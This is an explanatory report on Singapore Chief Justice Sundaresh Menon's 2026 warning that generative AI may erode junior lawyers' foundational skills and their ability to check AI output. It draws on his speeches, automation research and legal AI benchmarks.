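# The Singapore Chief Justice's 2026 warning that AI may erode young lawyers' skills

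## What did the Chief Justice say, and in what setting?

At the ceremony opening Singapore's legal year on 12 January 2026, Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon warned that AI may weaken the skills of the lawyers who use it. In *Response delivered at the Opening of The Legal Year 2026*, Menon (2026) said that AI is displacing the opportunities through which lawyers learn legal research, analysis, drafting and reasoning. He expected a loss of skill to follow, and thought that lawyers might then become worse at checking what AI produces. The warning takes up a few lines of a speech with 57 numbered paragraphs, but Menon had made the point before and repeated it to different audiences several times during 2026. The versions differ in ways that matter for judging whether he is right.

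### The ceremony and the speakers

Judges and lawyers in Singapore gather every January for the Opening of the Legal Year. The Attorney-General, who is the government's chief lawyer and prosecutor, and the president of the Law Society, which represents practising lawyers, address the judges. The Chief Justice then replies to both, which is why Chief Justice Menon's speech is titled "Response" and repeatedly addresses "Mr Attorney" and "Professor Tan". Much of the reply is routine business. In 2026 he welcomed new judges, appointed one Senior Counsel (the senior rank for advocates) and reported on the family courts, the small claims tribunals and the international commercial court. The year was also the 200th anniversary of the Second Charter of Justice, the 1826 instrument that established Singapore's courts, and Menon used the anniversary to introduce his remarks on the future of the profession.

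The Chief Justice heads the judiciary. The President appoints him, acting at his own discretion and in concurrence with the Prime Minister's advice, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Retirement of Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon and Appointment of Justice Sushil Nair* (2026). Sundaresh Menon has held the post since 6 November 2012. Much of the job is administrative. For instance, he led the courts' digital transformation and founded the college that trains judges. The office also gives him some say over how lawyers learn. In *The Future of the Legal Profession*, an address to a symposium of lawyers, Menon (2025) announced court directions under which junior counsel would ordinarily make part of the oral argument in many appeals.

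To practise law in Singapore, law graduates must pass professional examinations and complete a period of supervised practical training. The court can then admit them as "advocates and solicitors", a single title that covers both courtroom and office work. The Chief Justice addresses the new entrants at the Mass Call, the main admission ceremony.

Much of the learning comes after that, on the job. Lawyers count as junior, or young, for roughly their first five years after admission. They have traditionally spent much of that time on foundational tasks: legal research, document review, first drafts and checking authorities (making sure that the cases and statutes cited in a document exist and support the point). Senior lawyers need this work done, and juniors learn the trade by doing it.

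### What generative AI does in a law office

Generative AI is software that produces text or other content on request, such as a draft contract or a research memo. Lucien Wong, the Attorney-General, said that morning that his chambers of about 400 legal officers already use Harvey, a commercial AI product for lawyers (Wong, 2026, *Opening of the Legal Year 2026*). They also build their own tools, for national security reasons and because much of their work is unusual.

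One of these, CaseEdge, began as a summariser of judgments, and Wong expected that it would soon find relevant precedents and answer legal questions. Prollie is a chatbot that answers questions on criminal law and procedure from the chambers' database. Cadet reviews Singapore's treaty commitments to help officers assess whether a proposed policy could expose the country to international litigation. Prosecutors have software that helps them draft statements of facts for simple guilty pleas, and the officers who write Singapore's laws are testing tools that draft the explanatory statements to Bills.

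That list clearly overlaps with the foundational tasks. Law offices have their newest people summarise judgments, find precedents and write first drafts of routine documents.

Someone still has to check that the output is accurate, complete and supported by its sources. AI systems sometimes produce hallucinations, which are false content presented as fact, and the classic legal example is a court case that does not exist. A lawyer who cites such a case in a filing is responsible for it. A firm that uses software for drafting must therefore still check the drafts, and Menon worries about who will be able to do that.

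### Paragraph 21

The warning comes in the part of the speech on the future of the legal profession. Menon began that part with attrition, to which he gave more space than to AI, and then said that generative AI would upend both legal practice and how the profession trains its members. He then described four "workstreams", or lines of effort, that he had proposed at the symposium the previous July. They cover, in order, the education of lawyers, AI, mental wellness and opportunities abroad. The AI section follows a call to revamp the training of young lawyers and comes before a plea to take their stress seriously.

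Menon took it as obvious that lawyers will have a role in a world defined by AI, "perhaps even a greater role than before". He then turned to the risks. The first is that AI could "affect or even compromise" how lawyers develop their foundational skills, which he called a "real possibility". His examples were legal research, analysis, drafting and reasoning.

Of the four, research and drafting are tasks that a firm can knowingly hand to a machine. Analysis and reasoning are abilities that a lawyer exercises while doing such tasks. Nobody decides to delegate them, so any loss would be a side effect. Menon was also talking about the *development* of skills. At this point in the paragraph, he fears that lawyers will never acquire an ability because they never got the practice that would have built it.

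In the next sentence, Menon moved from possibility to expectation. As AI increasingly displaces the opportunities to develop these skills, he said, "we should expect skills degradation to take place". He also treated the displacement as already under way and growing. He offered no evidence for either claim. Paragraph 21 has no footnotes, while the passage on attrition a few paragraphs earlier has footnotes to survey results and membership data. That is not a serious fault in a ceremonial speech, but any support for these claims has to come from elsewhere.

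"Degradation" is ambiguous here. It ordinarily means that something a person had gets worse, which would make it skill decay, as when a competent lawyer stops doing research by hand and becomes rusty. But the cause Menon gave is a shortage of chances to learn, which produces people who were never good at it. He could be describing the profession as a whole, since the general level of skill drops if each new cohort learns less than the one before, even though no individual has lost anything. He may also have meant both skill decay and a failure to learn. Evidence that experienced people get rusty doesn't show that beginners fail to learn, and the two problems have different remedies.

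Menon then made his most cautious claim, which was also the one that got the warning noticed. He said the loss of skill "may even impact our ability to check the accuracy of AI-generated work product". He expected skills to degrade and thought it possible that checking would suffer as a result, but he did not predict that day that lawyers would lose the ability to check AI.

He concluded that the profession should focus on making sure lawyers can "manage, harness and remain in control of AI", and get the most out of it. He did not say what control consists of, although the only component he had mentioned was checking. He did not ask anyone to use less AI. Three paragraphs later he described, with evident approval, the new version of the legal database LawNet, which lets a practitioner ask a research question in ordinary language and get a summary with links to the primary sources. Legal research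 is the first skill on his list of those at risk. This is consistent if the aim is to control AI rather than abstain from it, but it shows how far he took its adoption for granted.

Taken literally, Menon's warning in paragraph 21 covers the entire profession, including people who learned their trade long before these AI tools existed. He spoke of "lawyers" throughout, and of "our ability" to check, without using the words "young" or "junior". The "our" may be only a speaker's courtesy, but he told the same audience that the magistrates who decide small claims had begun to receive AI summaries of their cases, so the bench also has some checking to do. Press reports have stressed young lawyers, understandably, because they still have the skills to learn. The paragraphs on either side are also largely about them, and Menon had just recalled the Law Society president's concern for junior lawyers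 in particular.

### What the other two speakers said

Wong was the more relaxed of the two. He said AI is changing how lawyers practise but will not change their role as trusted counsellors and faithful advocates. Clients mostly want to know what to do, he said, and they need a trained person with experience and discernment to tell them. He added that lawyers receive "instructions", not "prompts", because a lawyer sometimes has to refuse.

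Wong said that professional formation "remains as vital as ever" and that learning the technical skills would still take hard work. But he most wanted to hand down values such as honesty and diligence, along with interviewing witnesses, cross-examining and negotiating, which he regards as uniquely human skills. He recalled spending nights marking up documents in the late 1970s and said that nobody needs to do that now to become a lawyer, as long as they are the sort of person who would be willing to. He did not seem sorry that AI will take over most of the proof-reading.

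This is slightly at odds with the Chief Justice's warning. Software can take over the long hours with documents with little loss if they mainly tested a young lawyer's character, but something has to replace them if they taught the lawyer to notice what is wrong with a document. Wong did not discuss that.

In *Opening of the Legal Year 2026*, Tan Cheng Han (2026), the president of the Law Society, said that his greatest concern was instead that technology would probably "shrink the need" for the kind of work that many lawyers, especially junior ones, do today. He asked whether the profession is bound to become substantially smaller, and how that would affect careers, the supply of future senior lawyers and the law schools. He also feared that lawyers who lack access to the new tools, or do not understand them, would serve their clients less well. He proposed broadening lawyers' knowledge,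 starting with courses in accounting and finance, so that they are useful as business advisers whatever happens to the technology. He was confident that the profession would cope.

Tan was concerned about the amount of work and the number of people needed to do it, while Menon was concerned about what the people who remain will be able to do. Even a firm that kept all its juniors and gave each of them an AI assistant could find after some years that they had learned too little. Menon connected the loss of routine work with the ability to check AI output, which neither Tan nor Wong did that morning.

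### The same point in other speeches

The Chief Justice had already raised the subject at a litigation conference on 3 April 2024, where he said that lawyers would increasingly rely on AI, rather than on junior lawyers or paralegals, for research, drafting and other basic tasks. *Train law students on how to use AI in legal practice* (The Straits Times, 2024) reported his remarks a few days later and discussed what they meant for training.

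Menon gave the fullest early version of the warning in his symposium address of 29 July 2025, which was about making private practice a sustainable career. He first presented AI as a relief that would help younger colleagues do some routine tasks faster and better. Two paragraphs later, he said it would also make chances to learn scarcer, because juniors had traditionally built their competence by repeating basic tasks that generative AI is good at, such as document review and drafting. He said young lawyers must still acquire these skills, because it would otherwise be "impossible for them to meaningfully evaluate the output" of the tools.

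The Chief Justice's wording about checking was stronger in July ("impossible") than in January ("may even impact"). This doesn't necessarily mean he had lost confidence, because he was making different claims. In July he said that a lawyer without the skills cannot judge the output. In January he was predicting how much skill the profession will lose and how that will affect its checking, which he could be unsure about while still being certain of the July claim. The January statement also covered lawyers in general rather than just "our young lawyers". The July statement is the better guide to what he thinks the mechanism is.

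On 9 April 2026 he spoke to in-house lawyers, who work for a company rather than a law firm. Menon (2026), in *Corporate Counsel*, listed three pitfalls of adopting AI. One was that it performs unevenly, and can do brilliantly on a hard task and then fail without warning on one that looks easier. Another was undue reliance. If lawyers treat AI as infallible and stop using their own judgment, he said, critical thinking, domain expertise and professional judgment could "fade away". He cited a global survey of nearly 50,000 workers, not specifically lawyers, in which 46% critically evaluated AI output only rarely or sometimes. He also warned against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, often because it looks polished.

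The remaining pitfall was that "aggressive, unthinking AI adoption" might undermine young lawyers' professional development, because the tasks that train lawyers tend to be the ones most open to automation. The April speech thus distinguishes two problems that the term "skills degradation" had covered in January. Lawyers who already have good judgment may let it fade, which is skill decay, and newcomers may never develop it, which is failed skill formation. As a remedy, Menon proposed deliberate friction, which means requiring trainees to do certain tasks by hand or with only limited help from AI, then giving them structured feedback.

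In that speech, Menon described an American lawyer in a two-person firm who had written his own analytical frameworks and professional judgment into instruction files for an AI tool. The files are transferable, so a junior could apply that lawyer's standards from the first day on the job. Menon presented this as part of the promise of AI. But a junior who applies those standards without having learned them could produce good work for quite a while without being able to tell when the files are wrong.

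Eleven days later, on 20 April, he addressed the lawyers being admitted at that year's Mass Call. In a survey taken the week before, 92% of them had said that they already used AI in their work. In *A Profession in Transition*, Menon (2026) told them that AI can now produce in minutes a presentation comparing two legal systems on a point of law, which might once have taken a junior a day or more. Earlier generations had learned by reading deeply, researching carefully, checking authorities and preparing drafts, and had picked up "habits of mind" along with the technique. He added a point missing from the January passage, that it may simply become "uneconomic" to have young lawyers do this work. He asked how the profession could redesign its workflows so that juniors still acquire the instincts, discipline and judgment that the old tasks helped to give them.

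This time, the Chief Justice raised the issue of checking by citing a LexisNexis survey of almost 900 legal professionals in the UK. In the survey, 72% were concerned that lawyers who use AI will struggle to develop legal reasoning and argumentation, and 69% worried that new lawyers may lack verification and source-checking skills. These figures measure how many people are worried, not how well lawyers check their work.

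The speech was also hopeful about jobs. Menon said that if the profession handles AI well, the role of young lawyers will change rather than disappear, and that some of them might evaluate AI tools for their firms, set protocols and check outputs. But in an address the previous July, he had said that juniors who miss out on the basic work would be unable to evaluate AI output in any meaningful way. His optimism therefore depends on finding another way to teach them those skills first.

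At the July 2026 symposium, he turned to the senior lawyers who would have to do the teaching. Human Resources Online reported him as saying that "technical excellence as a lawyer does not automatically produce managerial or mentoring ability", and that organisations should deliberately equip their leaders to supervise and develop others. On 30 October, the Supreme Court of Singapore issued a press release, *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026), whose headline repeats a theme of both April speeches.

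### His retirement and successor

Menon will retire on 26 February 2027, after more than 14 years as Chief Justice, and Justice Sushil Nair will succeed him the same day. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Nair had worked in law for 35 years before joining the bench, most recently as deputy chief executive of the firm Drew & Napier and head of its corporate restructuring practice. He became a Judicial Commissioner in April 2025 and joined the Court of Appeal in June 2026. In the January speech that contains the warning, Menon welcomed Nair as one of the new faces on the bench. He also undertook to set the direction of a new Future of the Legal Profession Committee jointly with the Minister for Law, a task that will presumably pass to Nair.

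## Why would losing routine work make lawyers worse at checking AI?

Menon never laid out his warning as a formal argument, but the speeches of 2025 and 2026 together contain one:

1. Junior lawyers acquire their foundational skills by doing foundational tasks.
2. AI is taking over those tasks.
3. Without the practice, the skills never form in juniors, and they decay in lawyers who already have them.
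4. Checking AI output takes those same skills.

The conclusion is that lawyers will get worse at checking AI as they come to rely on it more.

Researchers could test most of this argument by measuring how juniors learn, what firms hand to AI and what happens to people who stop practising. The claim that checking takes the same skills as doing the work depends partly on what checking consists of, so working through an example can help us assess it.

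The conclusion depends on some premises more than others. If AI is not yet taking over the routine tasks, the warning is merely early. If juniors learn their trade in some other way, there is much less reason to worry about young lawyers, though older ones could still get rusty. But if checking AI's work does not require research and drafting skills, the conclusion fails, because lawyers could lose those skills and still catch AI's mistakes. The argument also assumes that nothing replaces the lost practice. Menon clearly thinks something could, since he keeps proposing new kinds of training, so his warning is best read as a prediction of what will happen if the profession does not change.

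Other judges share the premise about learning. Xu (2026), in *The New Legal Order*, told a legal technology forum that routine work has been how lawyers develop expertise, and that the path to becoming even a competent lawyer is now "less obvious, and harder to sustain". Aidan Xu is a Singapore High Court judge who chairs a committee on legal technology at the Singapore Academy of Law, the statutory body that trains and supports the profession. He spoke from experience, as Menon did, and offered no data on the point.

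### The same argument about factories

Bainbridge (1983) made much the same case about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that engineers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then keep the operator on to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The operator is left with the hardest part of the job but loses the daily practice needed to do it.

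Bainbridge described how an experienced operator can change a setting in very few moves and the process settles quickly, while a novice overshoots one way and then the other. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a machine may have become a novice again when something unusual goes wrong and he has to take over.

Knowledge also depends on practice. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works only by acting on it and seeing whether that worked. Bainbridge thought people would forget most of what they were taught in a classroom without practical exercises. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who used to run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

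The partners who check AI memos today mostly learned to research without AI, so the same could be true of law firms. If so, checking could look fine for years while people who trained before these tools do it, then get worse as they retire. Good checking in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against the warning.

Some of Bainbridge's argument doesn't apply to lawyers. She was often thinking of emergencies that allow only minutes or seconds, and of computers that make decisions too fast for anyone to follow, whereas a lawyer can usually spend an afternoon checking a memo against the sources. But lawyers get less warning of errors than plant operators do. Plants have alarms, and Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", while a memo that leaves out the most important case can look as polished as one that includes it.

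She also noticed that manual operators would come in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Lawyers who research a point themselves get a similar feel for it, because they know which lines of argument went nowhere and which cases they considered and rejected. Even a skilled lawyer who receives a finished memo lacks this knowledge and has to reconstruct it to judge the result.

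Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get so little practice. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) reviewed three areas of technology in light of her ironies.

### Three ways to miss an error

A lawyer can miss an error because she never learned to spot it, because she has lost the skill, or because she wasn't checking carefully. The client gets the same bad memo in each case, but a firm's fix for one cause may do nothing about the others.

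If lawyers who train with AI fail to form skills, they should do worse than their predecessors did at the same stage, including when they work without it. This gap would matter more as the predecessors leave. These lawyers need early practice with feedback, and telling them to be careful won't help. Some firms are moving in the opposite direction. *Training Lawyers for the Age of AI*, a paper from the training company Hotshot, quotes the head of learning at the law firm Goodwin, who envisions new associates doing quality control on software's document review instead of doing the first round by hand. She adds that this "takes a different skillset and judgment level". New associates would then start with the job that Bainbridge thought depended on years of doing the work manually.

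Skill decay should depend on how long ago lawyers last did the task themselves, so a partner who hasn't researched a legal point in three years might do worse than a second-year associate who did it last week. The remedy is regular practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant manually for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator if that was unrealistic. A law firm could do something similar quite cheaply by having partners occasionally write a memo from scratch.

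Automation bias can occur without any loss of skill. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display where little happened for only about half an hour. She added that operators will not monitor a machine properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Plant managers tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A form on which an associate ticks "citations verified" has the same weakness. If automation bias is the problem, it will get worse as AI improves, even among excellent lawyers, and more research drills would not fix it. A firm would have to change the check itself, for instance by requiring the associate to mark the passage in each source that supports the memo.

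Researchers could tell the mechanisms apart by giving lawyers a memo with a planted error and then warning them that it contains one. Those who find it only after the warning weren't paying attention. Those who still can't find it lack the skill, and their work history would suggest whether they ever had it. The distinction matters for Menon's argument because only failed skill formation depends on juniors losing their traditional tasks. Automation bias could occur even if every junior still did plenty of research by hand.

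### Checking a research memo

Xu gave his audience the example of an associate advising a client on consideration, which is what each side to a contract gives in return for the other's promise. A promise is generally not binding without it. In 2022 the associate would have picked search terms, read the results, and organised and written the memo. In 2026 she can type in the client's situation and get a full answer within minutes.

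Suppose, to invent some details, that the client is a builder whose customer promised him extra money to finish on time and then refused to pay. The AI's memo says the promise is binding and cites a dozen cases, and a junior lawyer has to check it.

A lawyer can check whether the cases cited by an AI exist by typing each citation into a legal database. Someone with no legal training could do this, and so could a program. Lawyers who file invented cases have usually not looked them up, and would have discovered the problem at once if they had. Court cases about fake citations are therefore better evidence of haste or automation bias than of lost skill.

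**Do they say what the memo claims?** Matching a quotation to its source is clerical too. But the quoted sentence may come from a dissenting judge, or from a passage that sets out the losing side's argument before rejecting it. The facts may also differ in a way that matters, for example if the customer in the cited case gained something from the new promise and this customer did not. To catch these problems, she has to read the judgment and know what to look for. Law schools teach students to read judgments, so a junior can probably do this, if slowly.

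New lawyers quickly get into the habit of checking that the cases they rely on are still good law. In the focus groups behind IAALS's *Building a Better Bar*, an American study of what new lawyers need to know, one participant said "we check and triple check" that nobody has overruled the law they rely on. Much of this work is clerical, because databases flag cases that a later court has expressly overruled. Databases help less when a higher court has undermined a case's reasoning without mentioning the case, or when a new statute has changed the rule.

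**Is a decisive case missing?** The junior can't look up a case that isn't on the page. Every citation can be real, accurate and current while the leading case, which isn't cited, goes the other way. In Xu's account of the old routine, the partner caught this by "recalling perhaps some other authority that was missed out", which he could do only because he knew the area. The junior can and should run her own search or ask a second AI tool, but she has to ask the right question. If the customer made the promise only because the builder threatened to walk off the site, the real issue may be duress, meaning illegitimate pressure, and a search about consideration may never bring it up.

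So the claim that checking takes the same skills is true of some checks and false of others. It is weakest for the check that gets the most publicity and strongest for the one that leaves no trace when it goes wrong. It is also uneven across the four skills on Menon's list. The junior needs research, analysis and reasoning to check this memo, but she barely needs drafting. (Drafting would matter more if she were checking a contract, where people who have written many of them notice the clause that isn't there.)

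In *Shaping the Future Lawyer*, Thiru (2026) wrote as president of the Commonwealth Lawyers Association that AI raises critical questions about whether foundational skills are still relevant. Judging by this example, lawyers still need to know the area of law to work safely, but they could stop looking up citations by hand without much harm if something reliable did it for them.

### When would worse checking do harm?

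Even if lawyers do get worse at checking, clients may not suffer, because the number of errors that reach them also depends on how many the AI makes. A toy model shows how the two interact:

missed errors = statements × error rate × share of errors missed

The figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

| | Statements in memo | Error rate | Share of errors missed | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
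| Careful checking | 40 | 10% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Poor checking | 40 | 10% | 50% | 2 |
| Poor checking, better AI | 40 | 1% | 50% | 0.2 |

The lawyer in the last row misses five times as large a share of the errors as the careful checker does, yet half as many get through. At an AI error rate of 2%, the same number would get through in both cases. At 1%, she could skip the check altogether and still let through only 0.4 errors per memo, the same as careful checking of the worse AI. Even if Menon is right that lawyers will lose some of their ability to check, their clients could still get more accurate advice, as long as AI improves faster than checking worsens.

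The model makes AI look better than it is in some ways, though. It counts a wrong page number and a fatal misreading as one error each. It also doesn't count a missing case, because an omission isn't a statement.

It also treats the error rate and the share of errors missed as independent, which Bainbridge gives us reason to doubt. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the junior goes from meeting about four errors in every memo to one in every two or three memos, so she has less reason to stay alert and fewer mistakes to learn from. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. If developers eliminate invented cases before subtle misreadings, lawyers will miss a larger share of the errors that remain, even if they haven't lost any skill.

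The number of uncaught errors also depends on how many memos lawyers produce. If AI makes memos so easy to write that lawyers write ten times as many, the memos will contain 400 statements instead of 40. With the better AI and poor checking, two errors would then go uncaught, as many as in the worst row of the table.

### Did the routine work teach much?

An obvious objection is that much of this work was drudgery and young lawyers will lose little without it. In the D.C. Bar's *This Boutique Firm is Redefining the New Associate Experience*, one associate said that after six months at the large firm Jones Day he was eager to do more than document review. He next clerked for a judge, and recalled dissecting cases in chambers after trials. He is only one person, quoted in an article about his new employer, but his view is unsurprising for a young lawyer.

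Menon has some sympathy with this complaint. In his July 2025 address he said that young litigators felt disillusioned because their role, even at a fairly senior level, consisted largely of research and administrative work. Later in the address he worried that AI would take such work away. The two concerns are consistent if juniors used to get too much of this work and may soon get too little, but he did not say how much is enough.

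The better version of the objection is that routine work teaches much less when no one reviews it, if, as Bainbridge held, people learn by acting and finding out whether it worked. The IAALS researchers held 50 focus groups with 201 American lawyers, including juniors and supervisors, between August 2019 and May 2020. Most of the new lawyers described taking substantial responsibility with little or no supervision. One was given 40 cases on the first day and told to "go". Another, at a large firm, calculated the damages for an international arbitration. Nobody reviewed the figures, and an error reduced the client's award. A partner at a large firm admitted to lacking patience with young associates because everyone was too busy.

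The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Advocating for Apprenticeship* describes on-the-job training as a constant of early legal careers in the United States, but almost always informal and without common standards. *The Leadership Imperative* (Westfahl and Wilkins, 2017) argued years before ChatGPT that the traditional training arrangement no longer suited the market. Under that arrangement, law schools taught students to think like lawyers, firms taught them to be lawyers, and corporate clients paid. Singapore may be similar. When the courts surveyed new lawyers at the April 2026 Mass Call, lack of guidance or mentorship was one of their three most common reasons for wanting to leave a workplace.

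All this suggests that the apprenticeship AI threatens taught lawyers less consistently than ceremonial speeches imply, though it doesn't show that the work taught nothing. Participants in the same focus groups said that hands-on practice made them deeply familiar with the law and so more efficient, while the rules they had memorised for exams were of little use. These are recollections rather than tests of skill, and they don't measure how much lawyers learn from a year of writing research memos. But they do support a modest form of Menon's premise, that some routine tasks teach a good deal, especially if a senior lawyer marks up the result, though a lawyer probably learns very little from the thousandth document in a review.

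### Legal databases raised similar fears

Scholars raised a similar concern when legal research moved from printed books to databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, warning that the change would encourage shallow reasoning. In *Accessing Law*, Krieger and Kuh (2014) called the change an "uncontrolled experiment" on the profession and tried to run a small controlled experiment.

Krieger's *The Challenges of Using Electronic Resources to Solve Ill-Structured Legal Problems* summarises an experiment in which researchers gave 20 law students at Hofstra University in New York a problem that no single case could answer. Ten worked in a library with only print sources, and ten worked at a computer with only electronic sources. The students thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers coded the transcripts. Secondary sources, such as textbooks that explain an area of law, made up 88% of what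 the print group consulted and 22% of what the online group did. The print group framed 62% of their searches around legal concepts, compared with 22% for the online group, who tended to search for the facts of the problem. The print group also browsed more, while the online group looked for a single case that directly addressed the problem.

The online group spent much more time on tort theories (civil wrongs such as negligence), while the print group leaned towards property law. The tool may therefore have influenced which area of law the students thought applied. Choosing the wrong area is the kind of mistake that is hardest to catch in the builder's memo.

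But the researchers did not assess whether anyone reached the right answer, and the legal concepts in the students' conclusions differed less than their methods did. The study had only ten novices in each group, too few to establish much. Krieger and Kuh also describe an earlier experiment that did measure accuracy, in which 28 advanced students answered questions with both kinds of source. The students were slightly more accurate with print when looking for a case with similar facts, and slightly more accurate online when looking for a legal rule. Lihosit, who studied practising attorneys and law firm librarians, rejected the prediction that computer research would restructure the legal system, and stressed that apprenticeship has always been part of American legal training.

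One of the Hofstra students said, "I wish I was a better book researcher", and regretted not knowing how to trace a case's later history in print. That is a foundational skill, but few people seem to mind losing it. Databases do the job well, and lawyers don't need the old technique to check the result. Some of the skills AI displaces will surely prove just as unnecessary.

The move from books to databases offers limited reassurance about AI, partly because the profession never found out how it affected lawyers' skills. Lawyers carried on, but that doesn't tell us whether they reason as well as they would have with books. Databases also took over much less of the work than AI does. They found cases, but lawyers still had to read them, decide which ones mattered and write the memo, and so got practice in analysis, reasoning and drafting.

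## Is AI really taking the work young lawyers learn on?

Unlike a database, AI can read cases and write a memo, often well, and most of Singapore's newest lawyers use it at work. It is much less clear how much practice at these tasks they have lost as a result, because most published figures instead measure what AI could do, how many people have tried it, or how many have jobs.

### Can AI do the tasks?

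In his April 2026 speech to in-house lawyers, Menon relied on two studies by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products. He said several leading tools already outperform lawyers on tasks such as summarising documents, and AI beat lawyers on every measure of legal research. Both statements are accurate, but he left out the tasks on which lawyers did better.

The *Vals Legal AI Report*, published by Vals AI in February 2025, compared AI products with lawyers. Law firms, mostly large American ones, contributed more than 500 sample questions with model answers. An outsourcing company recruited "average" lawyers to answer them without generative AI. The lawyers had two weeks and believed they were working for an ordinary client. Vals AI tested four products, each on whichever of the seven tasks its maker chose. Scores are percentages based on how many required points an answer contained.

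| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1 | 94.8 (Harvey) |
| Summarising documents | 50.3 | 77.2 (CoCounsel) |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7 | 77.8 (Harvey) |
| Extracting data | 71.1 | 75.1 (Harvey) |
| Building a chronology | 80.2 | 80.2 (Harvey) |
| Redlining (marking changes on a contract) | 79.7 | 65.0 (Harvey) |
| Searching EDGAR (US company filings) | 70.1 | 55.2 (Oliver) |

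The AI tools were well ahead on the first three tasks, but their lead on data extraction was within the margin of error. When asked to extract all the text that disclaimed warranties, each tool found only one or two of the three relevant clauses.

The study probably overstates the products' performance somewhat. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and LexisNexis did so after the report was written. An AI model marked the answers, and Vals AI had a customer relationship with at least one participant.

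Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the October study, covered legal research. ChatGPT and three specialist products answered 200 questions on American law, as did lawyers from a US firm who could use any research tool except generative AI. This time lawyers and law librarians marked the answers, without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

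The lawyers may have lost points for brevity, since Vals AI thinks their short, direct answers left out some items the markers were looking for. They still did better than AI on four of the ten types of question, with an edge where the answer called for context or judgment. Vals AI also reports that AI won on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and that lawyers won by an average of 9 where they came out ahead. Those can't be plain averages, because they would put the overall gap at about 21 points instead of 5 to 9. The study also didn't include the market leaders in legal research, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out, so it reveals little about the products that many firms pay for.

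Several AI tools matched or beat human lawyers in a contract-drafting test, in which the lawyers produced reliable first drafts in 56.7% of tasks, according to Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025). The lawyers worked in-house and had ten years' experience on average, while the drafting was of junior to mid-level difficulty, as LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) notes.

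### The 2026 tests

The 2025 scores are out of date, and newer tests are harder and use stricter marking. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 15 practising attorneys wrote 413 questions on American law, spending about four hours on each. An AI agent could search the web and a database of court opinions and read what it found before answering. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every required element and its citations passed a check. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, met this standard on 42.9% of questions, although it received 85.4% of the available marks.

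Without search tools, the same model got only 8.7% of the questions fully right, so its research ability came mostly from finding and reading legal sources, which is also how junior lawyers do research. All the models did worse when they had to reconcile conflicting authorities.

The scores have since risen. By 5 November 2026, the leading model on the public ranking of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 55.77% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 43.75% for Claude Opus 4.8. Muse Spark 1.3 Max was half a point behind the leader, and each question took it about five minutes and cost about 59 cents. Vals AI describes the questions as the kind of research "that junior associates and paralegals routinely perform".

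Lawyers might also do poorly on this test, though the ranking gives no score for them to compare with the AI tool's 56%. The average question has about nine required elements. Someone with an independent 90% chance of getting each one right would get all nine only 39% of the time. The lawyers in the 2025 studies earned roughly 50% to 80% of the available marks, so they probably would not have produced complete answers very often.

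In May 2026, Harvey, the company whose product Singapore's Attorney-General's Chambers uses, released a test of AI models on longer legal assignments. It has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas and over 75,000 marking criteria, according to LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026). To pass a task, a model must meet every criterion for that task, about 60 on average. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that the best model passed 7.1% of held-out tasks.

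Gemini 4 Argon had the best score in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) on 19 November, at 27.08%. Part of the increase may come from repairs to the test, because Harvey had removed 17 criteria that no model could have met, and missing a single criterion fails a task. But Gemini 4 Argon also met 96.3% of the individual criteria. If the held-out tasks have about as many criteria as the public ones, it missed roughly two per task.

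This matters more for young lawyers than the pass rate does. A firm that gets a draft with two gaps has little reason to ask a junior to start from scratch, but it will want someone to find the gaps. AI can therefore take over research and drafting long before it can finish an assignment unaided, leaving juniors with the checking, which Menon fears they won't have learned to do.

All the research tests cover American law, so they don't show how well AI handles Singapore's. In a 2026 study, 16 American law professors compared anonymous answers to students' questions about contract law and preferred the AI's answer to a fellow professor's 75% of the time, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. Explaining doctrine to students is easier than advising a client, but it is a large part of what a senior lawyer does for a junior.

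### Are Singapore's lawyers using it?

In April 2026, 92% of newly admitted lawyers told the courts that they used AI in their work, so AI has reached nearly all of the people whose training is at issue. The figure doesn't distinguish lawyers who ask AI for a first draft of every memo from those who use it to tidy up an email once a week. Because it counts people rather than firms, it could include juniors who use public tools without telling their employers, a practice that Menon called "shadow AI".

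People can use a tool without understanding it. In a 2025 survey he cited, 17% of the legal professionals polled in Singapore and Malaysia were "not at all confident" about how generative AI works and how they could use it, and another 36% were "unsure".

The list of tools that the Attorney-General gave in January is still the clearest account of what a Singapore law office has handed to AI. Companies' legal departments are also handing work to AI. A June 2026 headline in Lianhe Zaobao, *企业律师例行文书交AI 字里行间还须要自己来* (2026), translates roughly as "Corporate lawyers hand routine documents to AI, but must still read between the lines themselves". The newspaper reported that nearly 200 in-house lawyers had joined a generative AI training series that their association launched in January.

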